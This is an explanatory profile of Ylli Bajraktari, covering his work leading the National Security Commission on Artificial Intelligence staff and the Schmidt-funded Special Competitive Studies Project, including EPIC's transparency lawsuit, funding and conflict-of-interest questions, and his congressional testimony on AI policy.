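# Ylli Bajraktari and the Special Competitive Studies Project

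## Who is Ylli Bajraktari, and how did he come to lead a federal AI commission?

Ylli Bajraktari (also spelled Yll) is a former Pentagon and White House official who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US nonprofit that works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other emerging technologies. From 2019 to 2021 he was executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that Congress created to advise it and the president. He trained in international relations and public policy, not computer science. He was not a commissioner, but he matters to US AI policy because he led the staff behind proposals that Congress wrote into law, 19 of them in a single defence act by the commission's own count.

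### From Kosovo to the White House

Bajraktari was born in Kosovo and moved to the United States after the war there, according to the online wiki entry *Ylli Bajraktari*. He earned a bachelor's degree at George Washington University and a master's at Harvard. The fullest account of his early career, the Potomac Officers Club's speaker profile *Yll Bajraktari*, begins with work on conflict and its aftermath at the US Institute of Peace and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

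According to his official biography, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Ylli Bajraktari*, he joined the Defense Department in 2010, the only date it gives. He started as country director for Afghanistan, handling the department's dealings with that country, with the task of getting allies to send more troops. He then held the same post for India and worked on sharing military technology. After that he became special assistant to General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2011 to 2015, and prepared policy advice for Dempsey's role as the president's principal military adviser.

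Bajraktari then spent three years in senior staff posts under Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, whose signature project was the Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon usage, an "offset" counters an opponent's strength with a technology the opponent lacks. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet armies, and from the 1970s it added stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. By 2014 China and Russia had their own precision missiles and sensor networks, which could threaten American ships and bases from a distance. Work wanted to restore the American lead with AI, autonomous machines and closer teamwork between machines and soldiers. The Potomac Officers Club's speaker profile of Bajraktari calls his part in planning and carrying out the strategy "instrumental". Such profiles often exaggerate, but the job did involve him in the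 Pentagon's main effort on military AI several years before most of Washington took an interest.

In 2017 he moved to the White House as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's second national security adviser. He directed work across the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, and controlled which requests reached McMaster.

Some conservatives objected. Soon after the Trump aide Sebastian Gorka left the White House in August 2017, Conservative Review ran an article, now on TheBlaze, about Bajraktari and his brother Ylber, whom McMaster had made senior director for defence policy. It presented the two as influential Obama officials whom McMaster had quietly brought in while removing many of Trump's first hires. The National Security Council did not respond to the outlet. Bajraktari's defenders included Colin Kahl, Vice President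 Biden's former national security adviser, who described Bajraktari's earlier posts as "non-political". Several of these defenders had themselves served in the Obama administration, but Kahl's description fits the evidence better than the article's. Bajraktari holds the Defense Department's highest award for career civilian employees, and he was still employed by the Office of the Secretary of Defense after he left the White House. Career officials ordinarily stay when the presidency changes party. Whether a president's adviser should choose a career official as gatekeeper is a fair political question, but it is separate from whether Bajraktari was an Obama appointee.

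The complaint returned in March 2019, when The Washington Times (2019) reported that Democrats were leading the new AI commission. A Pentagon spokeswoman had no immediate comment. The newspaper called Bajraktari a National Security Council staff member under Obama and a former aide to Defense Secretary Ash Carter. Both details look wrong. Conservative Review, which had no reason to flatter him, placed him in Work's office in 2016 and reported that McMaster hired him under Trump. His three years with Work, who took office in 2014, would also have lasted until 2017. The aide to Carter was his brother. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Ylber Bajraktari* lists the brother's post as deputy chief of staff for policy to the secretary of defense. The newspaper seems to have confused the brothers' careers.

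From the White House, Bajraktari went to the National Defense University, which educates officers and officials, as a visiting research fellow on loan from the Pentagon. There he planned and ran the university's first AI seminar for rising military and civilian leaders. By early 2019 he had also managed a national security adviser's office and spent three years with Work, who was about to become the AI commission's vice chair. His most likely route to the job was through Work, though this is inferred from their time together.

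### The commission

Congress created NSCAI in the defence act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, took credit for leading the effort, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*. The commission's mandate was to find ways to "advance the development" of AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report lists the subjects Congress told it to examine, including competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, data standards, the risks of military use and ethics. Lawmakers had already decided that the United States should speed up AI, and they asked the commission how to do so and what the dangers were.

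The commission had 15 members. Members of Congress chose 12, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair and Work was vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google, a NASA laboratory scientist, a university president, a former telecommunications regulator, and Jason Matheny, who ran a research centre on security and technology. Under its charter, the commission was expected to have a budget of about $5 million a year and a staff of 26.

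### What the executive director did

All the commissioners had other jobs and met as a full group every other month, so the staff did the work between meetings. Emails that Bajraktari sent the commissioners between April and August 2019 show what the staff did from week to week.

Much of the work was building an office from nothing. The 24 April email in Bajraktari (2019), *NSCAI - Status Update*, reports nine staff, with six more due the following Monday. By 13 May there were 16. The recruits came from the State Department, the White House budget office, the House Armed Services Committee, the offices of the two most senior military officers, and the federal standards institute, which sent a computer scientist with more than 30 years' service. Agencies kept lending people. NSCAI's *Staff List* of 2021 names 44 people besides interns, including Army, Navy and Air Force officers, though some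 may have left by then.

He also ran the commission's internal operations. The commission began with five working groups, on research, national security applications, public-private partnerships, the workforce and international competitiveness. The partnerships group met once, in Silicon Valley on 7 May, and then became a staff project. By the end of May the commission had four working groups and three "special projects", on partnerships, responsible use and data. Staff wrote the agendas, found the briefers, summarised the discussions and drafted talking points for commissioners. Bajraktari reminded commissioners, including some of the country's best-known technology executives, more than once to set up their official email accounts, and asked commissioners to pay back $35 for breakfast and lunch. Commissioners who had not filed their paperwork would miss the morning session of the May plenary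 in Cupertino, California.

Because a government shutdown had delayed the commission's start, Bajraktari asked Schmidt and Work to let him ask Congress to extend it from October 2020 to March 2021. They agreed, and Congress extended it to October 2021. He and his staff met the White House's chief technology officer, its deputy chief of staff for policy, and the national security advisers to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders. By 1 July, he reported more than 80 meetings with outside experts.

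The staff also did the drafting. At the July plenary, Schmidt asked for a working draft of what the group "currently believes to be true". Bajraktari circulated one on 2 August and told the commissioners that it contained only claims and judgments, and that the explanation and evidence would follow once they had commented. Jassy sent back several comments a month later. Starting from a list of assertions is a common way to help a committee of busy people agree. Whoever writes the first list has a good deal of say over what the committee debates, although the commissioners were free to strike anything out.

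### The final report and what became law

On 1 March 2021, the commissioners approved their 756-page final report, which included draft bills and draft executive orders. Schmidt and Work stated its main finding in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade.

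The commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to write and coordinate a national technology strategy, as the National Security Council had done for security after 1945. They said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also wanted the federal government to spend $40 billion on AI research and development, and perhaps $35 billion on reviving the manufacture of advanced chips, most of which came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion a modest down payment and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions. To fix what they called the government's most conspicuous AI deficit, its shortage of skilled people, the commissioners proposed a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve of technologists. According to VentureBeat's *National Security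 Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, they also wanted the intelligence agencies to try to automate many tasks fully by 2030.

They advised against joining a global ban on autonomous weapons because Russian or Chinese promises to honour it would probably be empty, according to their draft as quoted in Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*.

All this was the commissioners' position. Bajraktari's one-page *Letter from the Executive Director*, included in the report, is much milder. He thanked the agencies that had lent staff and reported that nearly everyone the commission met agreed that AI is enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. He mentioned concerns that AI could worsen existing problems but did not mention China, probably because letters of thanks seldom name adversaries.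 Still, the omission means the report's sharpest lines are not evidence of what he himself thought in 2021.

NSCAI said that the defence act for fiscal 2021 contained 19 of its recommendations; ExecutiveGov, reporting on the commission's closure, put the number at "over 19". One recommendation made the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office for spreading AI through the armed forces, report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Another directed the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from technology companies.

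The commission counted the 19 provisions itself, which is a reason for some caution. A recommendation can appear in an act whose sponsors would have included it anyway, and 19 provisions are a small part of a bill that runs to 4,517 pages, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so the 19 provisions came from its earlier papers. In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners explained that they would publish proposals every quarter, partly because that year's budget and defence bills would come before the final report. Commissions often report once and then dissolve, but this one supplied text for a bill that Congress passes every year. Two of its allies, Langevin and Stefanik, led the House subcommittee that dealt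 with military technology.

After March 2021 Bajraktari worked to get the commission's remaining recommendations adopted. He told an online conference covered by Defense Daily that the commission had about six months to get the "low-hanging fruit" adopted, and that the big moves would need the White House and Congress to take ownership. The commission's officials had already met Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Bajraktari hoped that Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, would carry the plan forward inside the Pentagon. Groen was more guarded at the same event and said that a good deal of groundwork had to come first. When the commission closed that autumn, Congress was still considering several proposals for the next defence act, including one for formal assessments of the risks to privacy and civil liberties from any AI system that involves people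 in the United States.

### The fight over secrecy

Bajraktari's emails are public because the commission lost a lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, asked the Pentagon in February 2019, and the commission itself that September, for the commission's records and access to its meetings. It got neither and sued on 27 September 2019. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) rests chiefly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers as they go.

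EPIC had a solid factual case. According to EPIC's page about the lawsuit, the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 without giving public notice of any meeting or letting the public attend. EPIC exaggerated a little when it wrote in its complaint that the commission worked "almost entirely in secret". The commission sent Congress an initial report in July 2019, published a call for papers the same month and held a conference in November. But outsiders couldn't learn from any of these who was advising the commissioners or what the advice was.

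The government argued that the laws did not apply to the commission. Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC an emergency order in October 2019, but on 3 December he ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. He wrote that the text was plain and compared the government's plea not to read it literally to a stranger offering candy to a child, a line quoted in EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019). The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reasoning that a body can obey both laws because one covers existing records and the other covers future meetings. He also rejected a fallback argument that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted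 them. He held that they were temporary and worked intermittently.

McFadden dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because the commission could only advise. But he declared that the commission must give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. Levine (2020) noted in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that the rulings came early enough to affect the commission's last year, when it would settle its main recommendations.

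The commission released its first 105 pages of records in January 2020 and further batches almost every month for the next year. The April 2020 batch included Bajraktari's status reports and gave the public its first look at the working groups. The emails show who met, where and when, but most of the discussion is redacted under an exemption for internal deliberations. By March 2021, NSCAI had released more than 2,500 pages and held five public plenaries, with about 15 hours of deliberation streamed online. In its preface, NSCAI credited these to its commitment to transparency and did not mention EPIC's lawsuit. The two sides settled EPIC's legal fees in July 2021, and the court closed the case.

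The argument over secrecy reflected a disagreement about whose interests the commission served. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told WIRED that it was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose advice could bring technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. EPIC (2021) complained that the final report urged useful safeguards but proposed no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact. Bajraktari defended the commission to WIRED, saying that most of the 15 commissioners did not come from the technology industry, that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as allied governments. Horvitz made a similar point about consultation to Defense One (2021) and said he had abstained from developing some of the recommendations.

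Bajraktari's arithmetic is right for the commission as a whole, since five of the 15 members, counting Schmidt, came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle. It works less well for the working group on American leadership in AI research. According to his own status reports, that group had three members: Moore of Google, Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Horvitz of Microsoft. This doesn't prove that they skewed the advice, and people who know how frontier research works are hard to find outside such firms. But the public could have weighed facts like this in 2019 if the commission had published its papers from the start.

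The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later, Eric Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor without the commission's legal mandate. Bajraktari was its chief executive, and Robert Work was on its board.

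## What is SCSP, who pays for it, and what has Bajraktari done with it?

SCSP is a think tank that also runs large public events. It aims to prepare the country to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". It covers much the same subject as NSCAI and has many of the same people, but its money has come from Schmidt's family foundation.

### The Rockefeller model

Schmidt took SCSP's format from the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger, then a young Harvard academic, led. The founders named it as their inspiration in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Rockefeller and Kissinger convened panels of prominent people to study the country's main problems at home and abroad and propose a national strategy. The panels published their reports one by one, and a collected edition, *Prospect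 for America*, followed in 1961. The best-known report, on defence, came out in January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and called for much higher military spending.

SCSP copied the private funding, the bipartisan membership and most of the name. It also copied the panels, and several of its current staff started on its panels for the economy and for future technology platforms. Kissinger, by then 98, endorsed the new project and said that the country was at "a similar historical moment". He was not a neutral judge, since he and Schmidt were about to publish a book on AI together.

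Rockefeller was rich and politically ambitious, and he won the governorship of New York in 1958, while his panels were still reporting. In comparing their project to his, SCSP's founders did not mention that both also let a wealthy founder choose which national problems deserved study. This doesn't make the studies bad, but it is a reason to look at who runs and funds SCSP.

### The people in charge

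Schmidt is chair and Bajraktari is president and chief executive. Four others joined Schmidt on the board at the launch. Robert Work and Michèle Flournoy had held senior Pentagon posts under Obama. Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser under Trump, and Mac Thornberry was a Republican congressman who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. The board is bipartisan, as SCSP says, but all four are known for their work in defence and national security. SCSP makes recommendations about the whole economy and society, so it might have wanted someone from outside those fields.

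It is also a board of advisers. In 2021 the directors of the Schmidts' foundation held the legal authority over SCSP's money: Eric Schmidt, Wendy Schmidt and Eric Braverman.

Schmidt is SCSP's public face. When SCSP released its first big report on 12 September 2022, he and Work presented it to the press. The Project for Media and National Security's *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022) records that Work had to start alone because Schmidt was flying back from a private trip to Ukraine. Schmidt has also appeared before Congress as SCSP's chair. His biography for a March 2023 hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023), lists that role before his years at Google. In April 2025 he testified as SCSP's chair again, to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, about AI's need for electricity.

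Bajraktari builds and runs the organisation, as he did at the commission. At the launch Schmidt said he could not think of anyone better to lead the effort and that Bajraktari was already assembling a team. SCSP's *Who We Are* lists 44 staff besides Bajraktari, about as many people as NSCAI had in 2021. Twelve of the 44 had worked for the commission, including Michael Gable, its chief of staff, who is now SCSP's chief operating officer. The commission's general counsel is SCSP's legal director, its head of communications does the same job at SCSP, and two of its former directors of legislative affairs now handle relations with government. Other staff came from the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon.

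Keeping the team together saved Bajraktari from building an office from nothing a second time. It also let people who had written the commission's recommendations keep promoting them after the commission closed. One of the 12, Angela Ponmakha, had been responsible for the commission's compliance with the open-meetings law under which EPIC sued it. SCSP needs nobody in that role, because a private project can meet whomever it likes and keep its documents private.

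SCSP's list of current and former expert advisers also includes at least four NSCAI commissioners, among them Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore, formerly of Google. Other advisers on the list are Jim Langevin, who helped to create the commission in Congress, H.R. McMaster, Bajraktari's old boss at the White House, and Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre.

Bajraktari's brother Ylber is SCSP's vice president for policy, responsible for defence, intelligence and special projects. An undated SCSP profile on The Cipher Brief, a security news site, lists him as a senior adviser. He is qualified for the work, having spent 13 years at the Pentagon and the White House and then, according to SCSP, worked as a geopolitical strategist at Goldman Sachs. Still, because his brother is the chief executive, his position raises the question of who hired him and who reviews his work. SCSP's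 biographies of the two men do not mention that they are related.

### The money

SCSP began as a project inside a private foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The Fund's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, lists the "Schmidt Special Competitive Studies Project" among the Fund's own charitable activities. The project was the second largest of these, at $2,046,073, after a talent award for teenagers at $10.4 million. The return also lists Bajraktari among the Fund's officers, as chief executive of the project.

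SCSP therefore had no revenue of its own to report in 2021, only what the Fund chose to spend on it. The Fund named Eric and Wendy Schmidt as the only managers who had given more than 2% of all the contributions it had ever received. It ended 2021 with $1.7 billion in assets, so $2 million was a small sum for it, even for the few months after SCSP's October launch.

ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* collects the Fund's later returns, which show how large SCSP's funder is. The totals below are for the whole Fund, which also supports many other causes, including a large science programme.

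| Year | Fund's revenue | Of which contributions | Fund's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $412.2 million | $359.5 million | $78.3 million |
| 2022 | $126.5 million | $23.3 million | $186.1 million |
| 2023 | $357.9 million | $233.7 million | $374.7 million |
| 2024 | $406.8 million | $255.3 million | $313.0 million |

Salaries give a rough idea of SCSP's growth. In 2022 the Fund paid Bajraktari $579,500 and paid Gable, Ponmakha and the head of communications, Tara Rigler, about $1.07 million between them. Those four salaries came to about four-fifths of what SCSP had cost in 2021. SCSP now has more than 40 staff, so a full year must cost several times the 2021 figure.

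The Fund paid Bajraktari $341,718 in 2023 and listed him as chief executive "thru 05/2023", although he did not leave SCSP. In 2024 it listed him as chief executive again but paid him nothing, while still paying Gable and Ponmakha. The most likely explanation is that another organisation took over his salary. If so, the Fund's returns no longer show the full cost of SCSP, and other donors may have joined the Schmidts.

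SCSP's legal form also limits what it may do. Federal law taxes private foundations on money they spend on lobbying, but exempts nonpartisan research and any technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing. The Fund told the tax authorities that it made no attempt to influence legislation in 2021. SCSP now has a government affairs team of four. This is compatible with the Fund's statement, because the legal definition of lobbying is narrow and an organisation can give Congress a lot of advice without meeting it.

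### Reports, commissions and events

Bajraktari's SCSP began the way NSCAI had, with staff working towards one large report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, which Schmidt and Work presented in September 2022. Four days later SCSP held a Global Emerging Technology Summit in Washington, where President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke.

SCSP's output has since become more varied. It has written memos to the president on technology policy, and it publishes a newsletter and several podcasts, including *Strait Forward*, which is about Taiwan. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)* lists reports on the supply chain for fusion energy, robotics, electric vehicles and China's challenge to the United States in space. *The Digital Case Officer* is about AI in espionage, and *Adaptation of War* draws lessons from recent conflicts. Much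 of this work has little to do with AI itself. Its common concern is China, and SCSP has tended to add subjects in which it thinks China could take or keep the lead.

Fusion has become a speciality of SCSP, which has staff dedicated to it. SCSP set up a fusion commission, which Bajraktari co-chaired with Senators James Risch, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. Unlike NSCAI, the commission was a private initiative, but having sitting senators as co-chairs gave it some of the same standing and gave its proposals a direct route to Congress.

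SCSP has also taken on the International Strategy Forum, a programme that the Schmidts' foundation used to run separately. The forum brings young people from different fields together with experts in foreign policy and technology. The Fund spent $1.3 million on it in 2021, and SCSP staff now support its fellowship.

SCSP's biggest departure from NSCAI is the AI+ Expo, which it has run in Washington since 2024. Technology companies exhibit their products, and officials, officers, researchers and students come to see them and hear talks. The expo suits Bajraktari's interest in adoption, meaning the spread of AI into everyday use, because agencies need to see products before they can buy them. It also means that SCSP hosts companies that want government contracts.

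SCSP works with such companies in other ways. In October 2025 SCSP and NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced a joint task force on AI and the future of work. NVIDIA sells more chips when employers adopt AI faster, so it has a stake in what the task force concludes about jobs.

### How much influence?

Sullivan's speech at the 2022 summit looks at first like a success for SCSP. He said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in some technologies, including advanced chips, and had to keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. SCSP had just published a report on competition with China in these technologies.

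But rules that complex take months to draft, so a report published on 12 September is very unlikely to have produced them. SCSP demonstrably supplied the stage and the audience. Its staff may have argued privately for tighter controls beforehand, and several had the contacts to do so, but the sequence of events is not evidence that they did.

It is also hard to credit SCSP for policies based on ideas it inherited from NSCAI. SCSP has continued to promote the Technology Competitiveness Council, the White House body that NSCAI's commissioners proposed in 2021. If a president created one, SCSP could claim at most to have sustained interest in the idea. SCSP's statement of 23 July 2025 welcoming the White House's AI plan doesn't show that SCSP influenced it, since many organisations welcomed the plan, including some that had no part in it.

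### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Schmidt invests in AI companies and also funds SCSP, which urges the government to buy and promote AI. EPIC, the group that sued NSCAI, calls SCSP "a privatized version of the AI Commission". It points out that Schmidt is a founding investor in SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that came out of Google's parent, Alphabet. It also objects to an SCSP blog post that, according to EPIC, attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" and "virtue signaling". If EPIC's description is fair, SCSP dismissed the motives of people who want regulation while its own founder stood to gain from less of it.

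The conflict-of-interest complaint against Schmidt dates from his time on the commission. According to EPIC, his financial disclosure as a commissioner ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and the government withheld all of it. Newsio reported that he made several direct investments in AI start-ups while he was chair. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest", though technically legal. Newsio found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule. The criticism resumed after SCSP's 2022 report. Santa Clara University's *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report* describes him as appearing to have conflicting interests.

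The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates technology companies, makes a different charge, that Schmidt warned American policymakers about China's AI industry while pursuing personal and business ties with it. This doesn't fit well with the simpler theory that he talks up the Chinese threat to enrich his American companies, because someone with money in both countries could lose from the restrictions such warnings encourage. But it does raise doubts about whether he believes the threat is as grave as he says.

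SCSP declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project. Schmidt has disclosed some of his interests, but in little detail. A form he completed before a House hearing in May 2023 included a question about whether he had duties to any organisation with an interest in the subject. Schmidt (2023) answered that he had "numerous investments", some of them through funds that others manage, and roles at companies "in a wide variety of industries". He named four, including SandboxAQ and Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military. His answer showed that a conflict was possible, but not how much money he had in any company or which of SCSP's proposals would help it.

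When critics attacked NSCAI on the same grounds, Bajraktari could reply that lawmakers and federal agencies had appointed the commissioners. He can't say that about SCSP, because Schmidt is its founder, chair and known funder. Others at SCSP also have something to gain. Its past and present expert advisers include the venture capitalists Ben Horowitz, Reid Hoffman and Ted Schlein.

None of this shows that SCSP's advice is wrong. Many people without AI investments also want the government to adopt AI faster, and Schmidt is rich enough that profit may not be his main motive. But SCSP could easily address much of the criticism by listing the relevant holdings of Schmidt and its advisers in each report.

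## What has Bajraktari told Congress?

Bajraktari's requests to Congress have changed less than his reasons for them. In October 2023 he told senators that the United States had to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies to keep its lead over China. In June 2025 he told a House committee that widespread use of AI would matter more than having the best models. Both times he asked for research money, shared computing power, easier immigration for skilled people and a White House technology council.

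### The 2023 Senate statement

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held a series of AI Insight Forums to help senators decide what to do about AI. Reporters could not attend, so Bajraktari's five-page written statement is the best public evidence of what he told the senators.

In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, Bajraktari built his case on "innovation power", which he defined as the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies. Schmidt had published almost the same definition in *Foreign Affairs* earlier that year, with "adapt" in place of "integrate". The definition is useful because a country can be good at one of the three and bad at another. A country that invents a technology gains little if its companies and armed forces don't use it. Bajraktari thought the United States was ahead on invention because it had almost all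 the leading generative AI models and the leading biotechnology, fusion and quantum companies. He worried about China's deliberate effort to tie research, industry and the state together.

In later testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Schmidt (2025) described innovation power differently, as collaboration between government, private industry and academia. Such collaboration is one way to get the ability Bajraktari meant, but it is harder to measure. Researchers can count leading models or survey how many firms use AI, but it is much less clear what would show that a country had enough collaboration.

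Bajraktari asked the senators for five things. The first was $32 billion for non-defence AI research, a figure he took from NSCAI. He didn't specify in his statement how many years the money should cover, but NSCAI had meant $32 billion a year, to be reached by doubling spending every year until fiscal 2026. He wanted Congress to start by fully funding the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That law funded new chip factories but only authorised most of its research budgets, so Congress still had to appropriate the research money each year.

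He also asked Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers and students, which NSCAI had proposed too. He wanted this partly to stop AI expertise from concentrating in a handful of companies. This doesn't fit well with the view that SCSP simply promotes what large technology firms want, although some of those firms sell the computing power the resource would need.

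On talent, he wanted a higher cap on H-1B visas, the temporary work visas that many foreign engineers use. He proposed a national commission on automation and the future of work to study how people could retrain and best work alongside machines. He also wanted the government to write guidelines for using generative AI safely in classrooms.

The fourth request was for two new offices. NSCAI's Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, would set strategy. An Office of Global Competition Analysis would track long-term global trends, identify which technologies mattered for national security, and report its findings to the council. The split is sensible, because officials committed to a strategy are not the best judges of whether the country is winning. But Bajraktari did not say how the office would stay independent while working for the council.

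His last request was about governance. In the near term, he wanted existing regulators to handle AI within their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration already does for AI in medical devices. They could not check every model or tool, so he wanted them to focus on uses with very large consequences for society. He included benefits as well as harms, presumably because a regulator can do damage by obstructing a valuable use. SCSP promised a framework for identifying such uses and published one that November with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. He wrote that in the longer term, a central authority could regulate issues that cut across sectors and fill the gaps between them.

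"Could" is a weak word, and he didn't say what would make such an authority necessary. Still, he told the senators that governments that balanced innovation with safety would gain a competitive advantage. That is very different from the dismissive tone EPIC found in SCSP's blog post on regulation.

His plan is weakest on general-purpose models. A bank regulator deals with a model when a bank uses it, but no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for a model that is dangerous in itself, for example because it is very good at hacking. Under Bajraktari's plan, that problem would probably have to wait for the central authority.

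### The 2025 House hearing

On 5 June 2025 Bajraktari testified under oath to the House Oversight Committee about the government's use of AI. The transcript, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with a long quarrel about Elon Musk. Democrats moved to subpoena him over the work of his cost-cutting team, DOGE, and Republicans blocked the motion 21 to 19. Many of the Democrats' later questions were about DOGE and went to Bruce Schneier, a security expert they had invited, while Bajraktari mostly answered questions from Republicans.

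He said his "one clear point" was that future national advantage would depend on who had built the necessary digital infrastructure and adopted AI most deeply across society, not on who had the best models. He asked the committee to imagine that the United States had failed to embrace electricity a century ago and had left that advantage to its competitors. The House Oversight Committee's summary, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes a grander version, presumably from his written testimony, in which AI is "the new electricity" and the nation that masters and fully adopts it will write the rules for a new age.

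Bajraktari said the United States still led in AI research, but that its "primary disadvantage" was that it was slow to adopt the results. He blamed bureaucratic inertia, outdated computer systems and workers who knew too little about AI. News From The States reported the remark about slow adoption as applying to government, which was the subject of the hearing, but Bajraktari was talking about the whole of society.

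He gave several figures on what China was doing, and they are broadly right. The $47.5 billion chip fund exists, but "recently announced" was a loose description, since Beijing had set it up in May 2024. His figure of $500 billion for China's research and development spending in 2024 matches the 3.6 trillion yuan that China's statistics bureau reported, converted at market exchange rates. Spending had indeed more than tripled since 2012. Chinese officials have said since 2022 that their country has over 60% of the world's 5G base stations.

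Bajraktari's conclusion that China was on track to overtake the United States in research spending depends on how the spending is measured. American spending was already above $900 billion a year, and China was not close at market exchange rates. It comes close only after an adjustment for lower Chinese wages and prices. That adjustment is reasonable, because a given sum pays for more research in China, but it also puts China's spending well above $500 billion. Bajraktari seems to have taken his figure from market exchange rates and his conclusion from the adjusted comparison.

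A bigger problem is that none of these figures measures AI adoption. The chip fund and the research budget are about producing technology. The 5G figure bears on digital infrastructure, but it doesn't show how many firms or agencies use AI. Survey data on AI use in the two countries would have been better evidence for his one clear point.

He then made five requests:

- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, modelled on the country's approach to the space race, which would also push federal agencies to adopt AI
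- $32 billion for non-defence AI research "over time", and a law to put NAIRR on a permanent footing
- a national talent strategy, with no cap on green cards for the best scientists and engineers, and AI literacy taught throughout the education system
- an overhaul of federal procurement, so that agencies could buy new AI products quickly
- stronger alliances on AI, 5G and cybersecurity

He described the research money as "doubling" current spending to $32 billion. That cannot be right, because federal agencies were spending only a few billion dollars a year on non-defence AI research. He was probably referring to NSCAI's plan to double the budget every year.

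The requests only partly fit his diagnosis. Faster procurement, AI literacy and a council that pushes agencies to use AI would all help with slow adoption. More research money, NAIRR and green cards for top scientists would mainly strengthen research, where he had just said the United States was ahead. He could reasonably have argued that a lead in research can disappear and that people trained in research often go on to build products, but he didn't do so in his five minutes.

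### His answers to the committee

Stephen Lynch, the senior Democrat present, said that the Trump administration had just cancelled $325 million in grants for science and mathematics education, and asked whether this would help the country's AI effort. Bajraktari answered that schools needed a strategic approach to AI, that China was introducing it at every level of education, and that children would gain enormously from having an "Einstein" AI tutor in their pockets. Lynch interrupted to say that learning maths and science would probably help as well. Bajraktari never said whether the cuts were a mistake. He may have been cautious because his organisation needs support from both parties, but the question bore directly on the talent he wanted the country to produce.

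Bajraktari suggested starting work on common AI standards within Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Andy Biggs, a Republican, objected that Britain was trying to get a back door into Apple's systems and would not disclose how it would protect people's privacy. He asked whether the United States could fully trust such partners. Bajraktari said he understood the concern but that the United States could not confront China alone. Without common security protocols, he warned, the Chinese Communist Party would probably have access to "all our data" by the end of the decade. That did not answer Biggs's concern about what an ally might do with Americans' data. Bajraktari spoke of removing obstacles between the allies but did not say what protection Americans should get in return.

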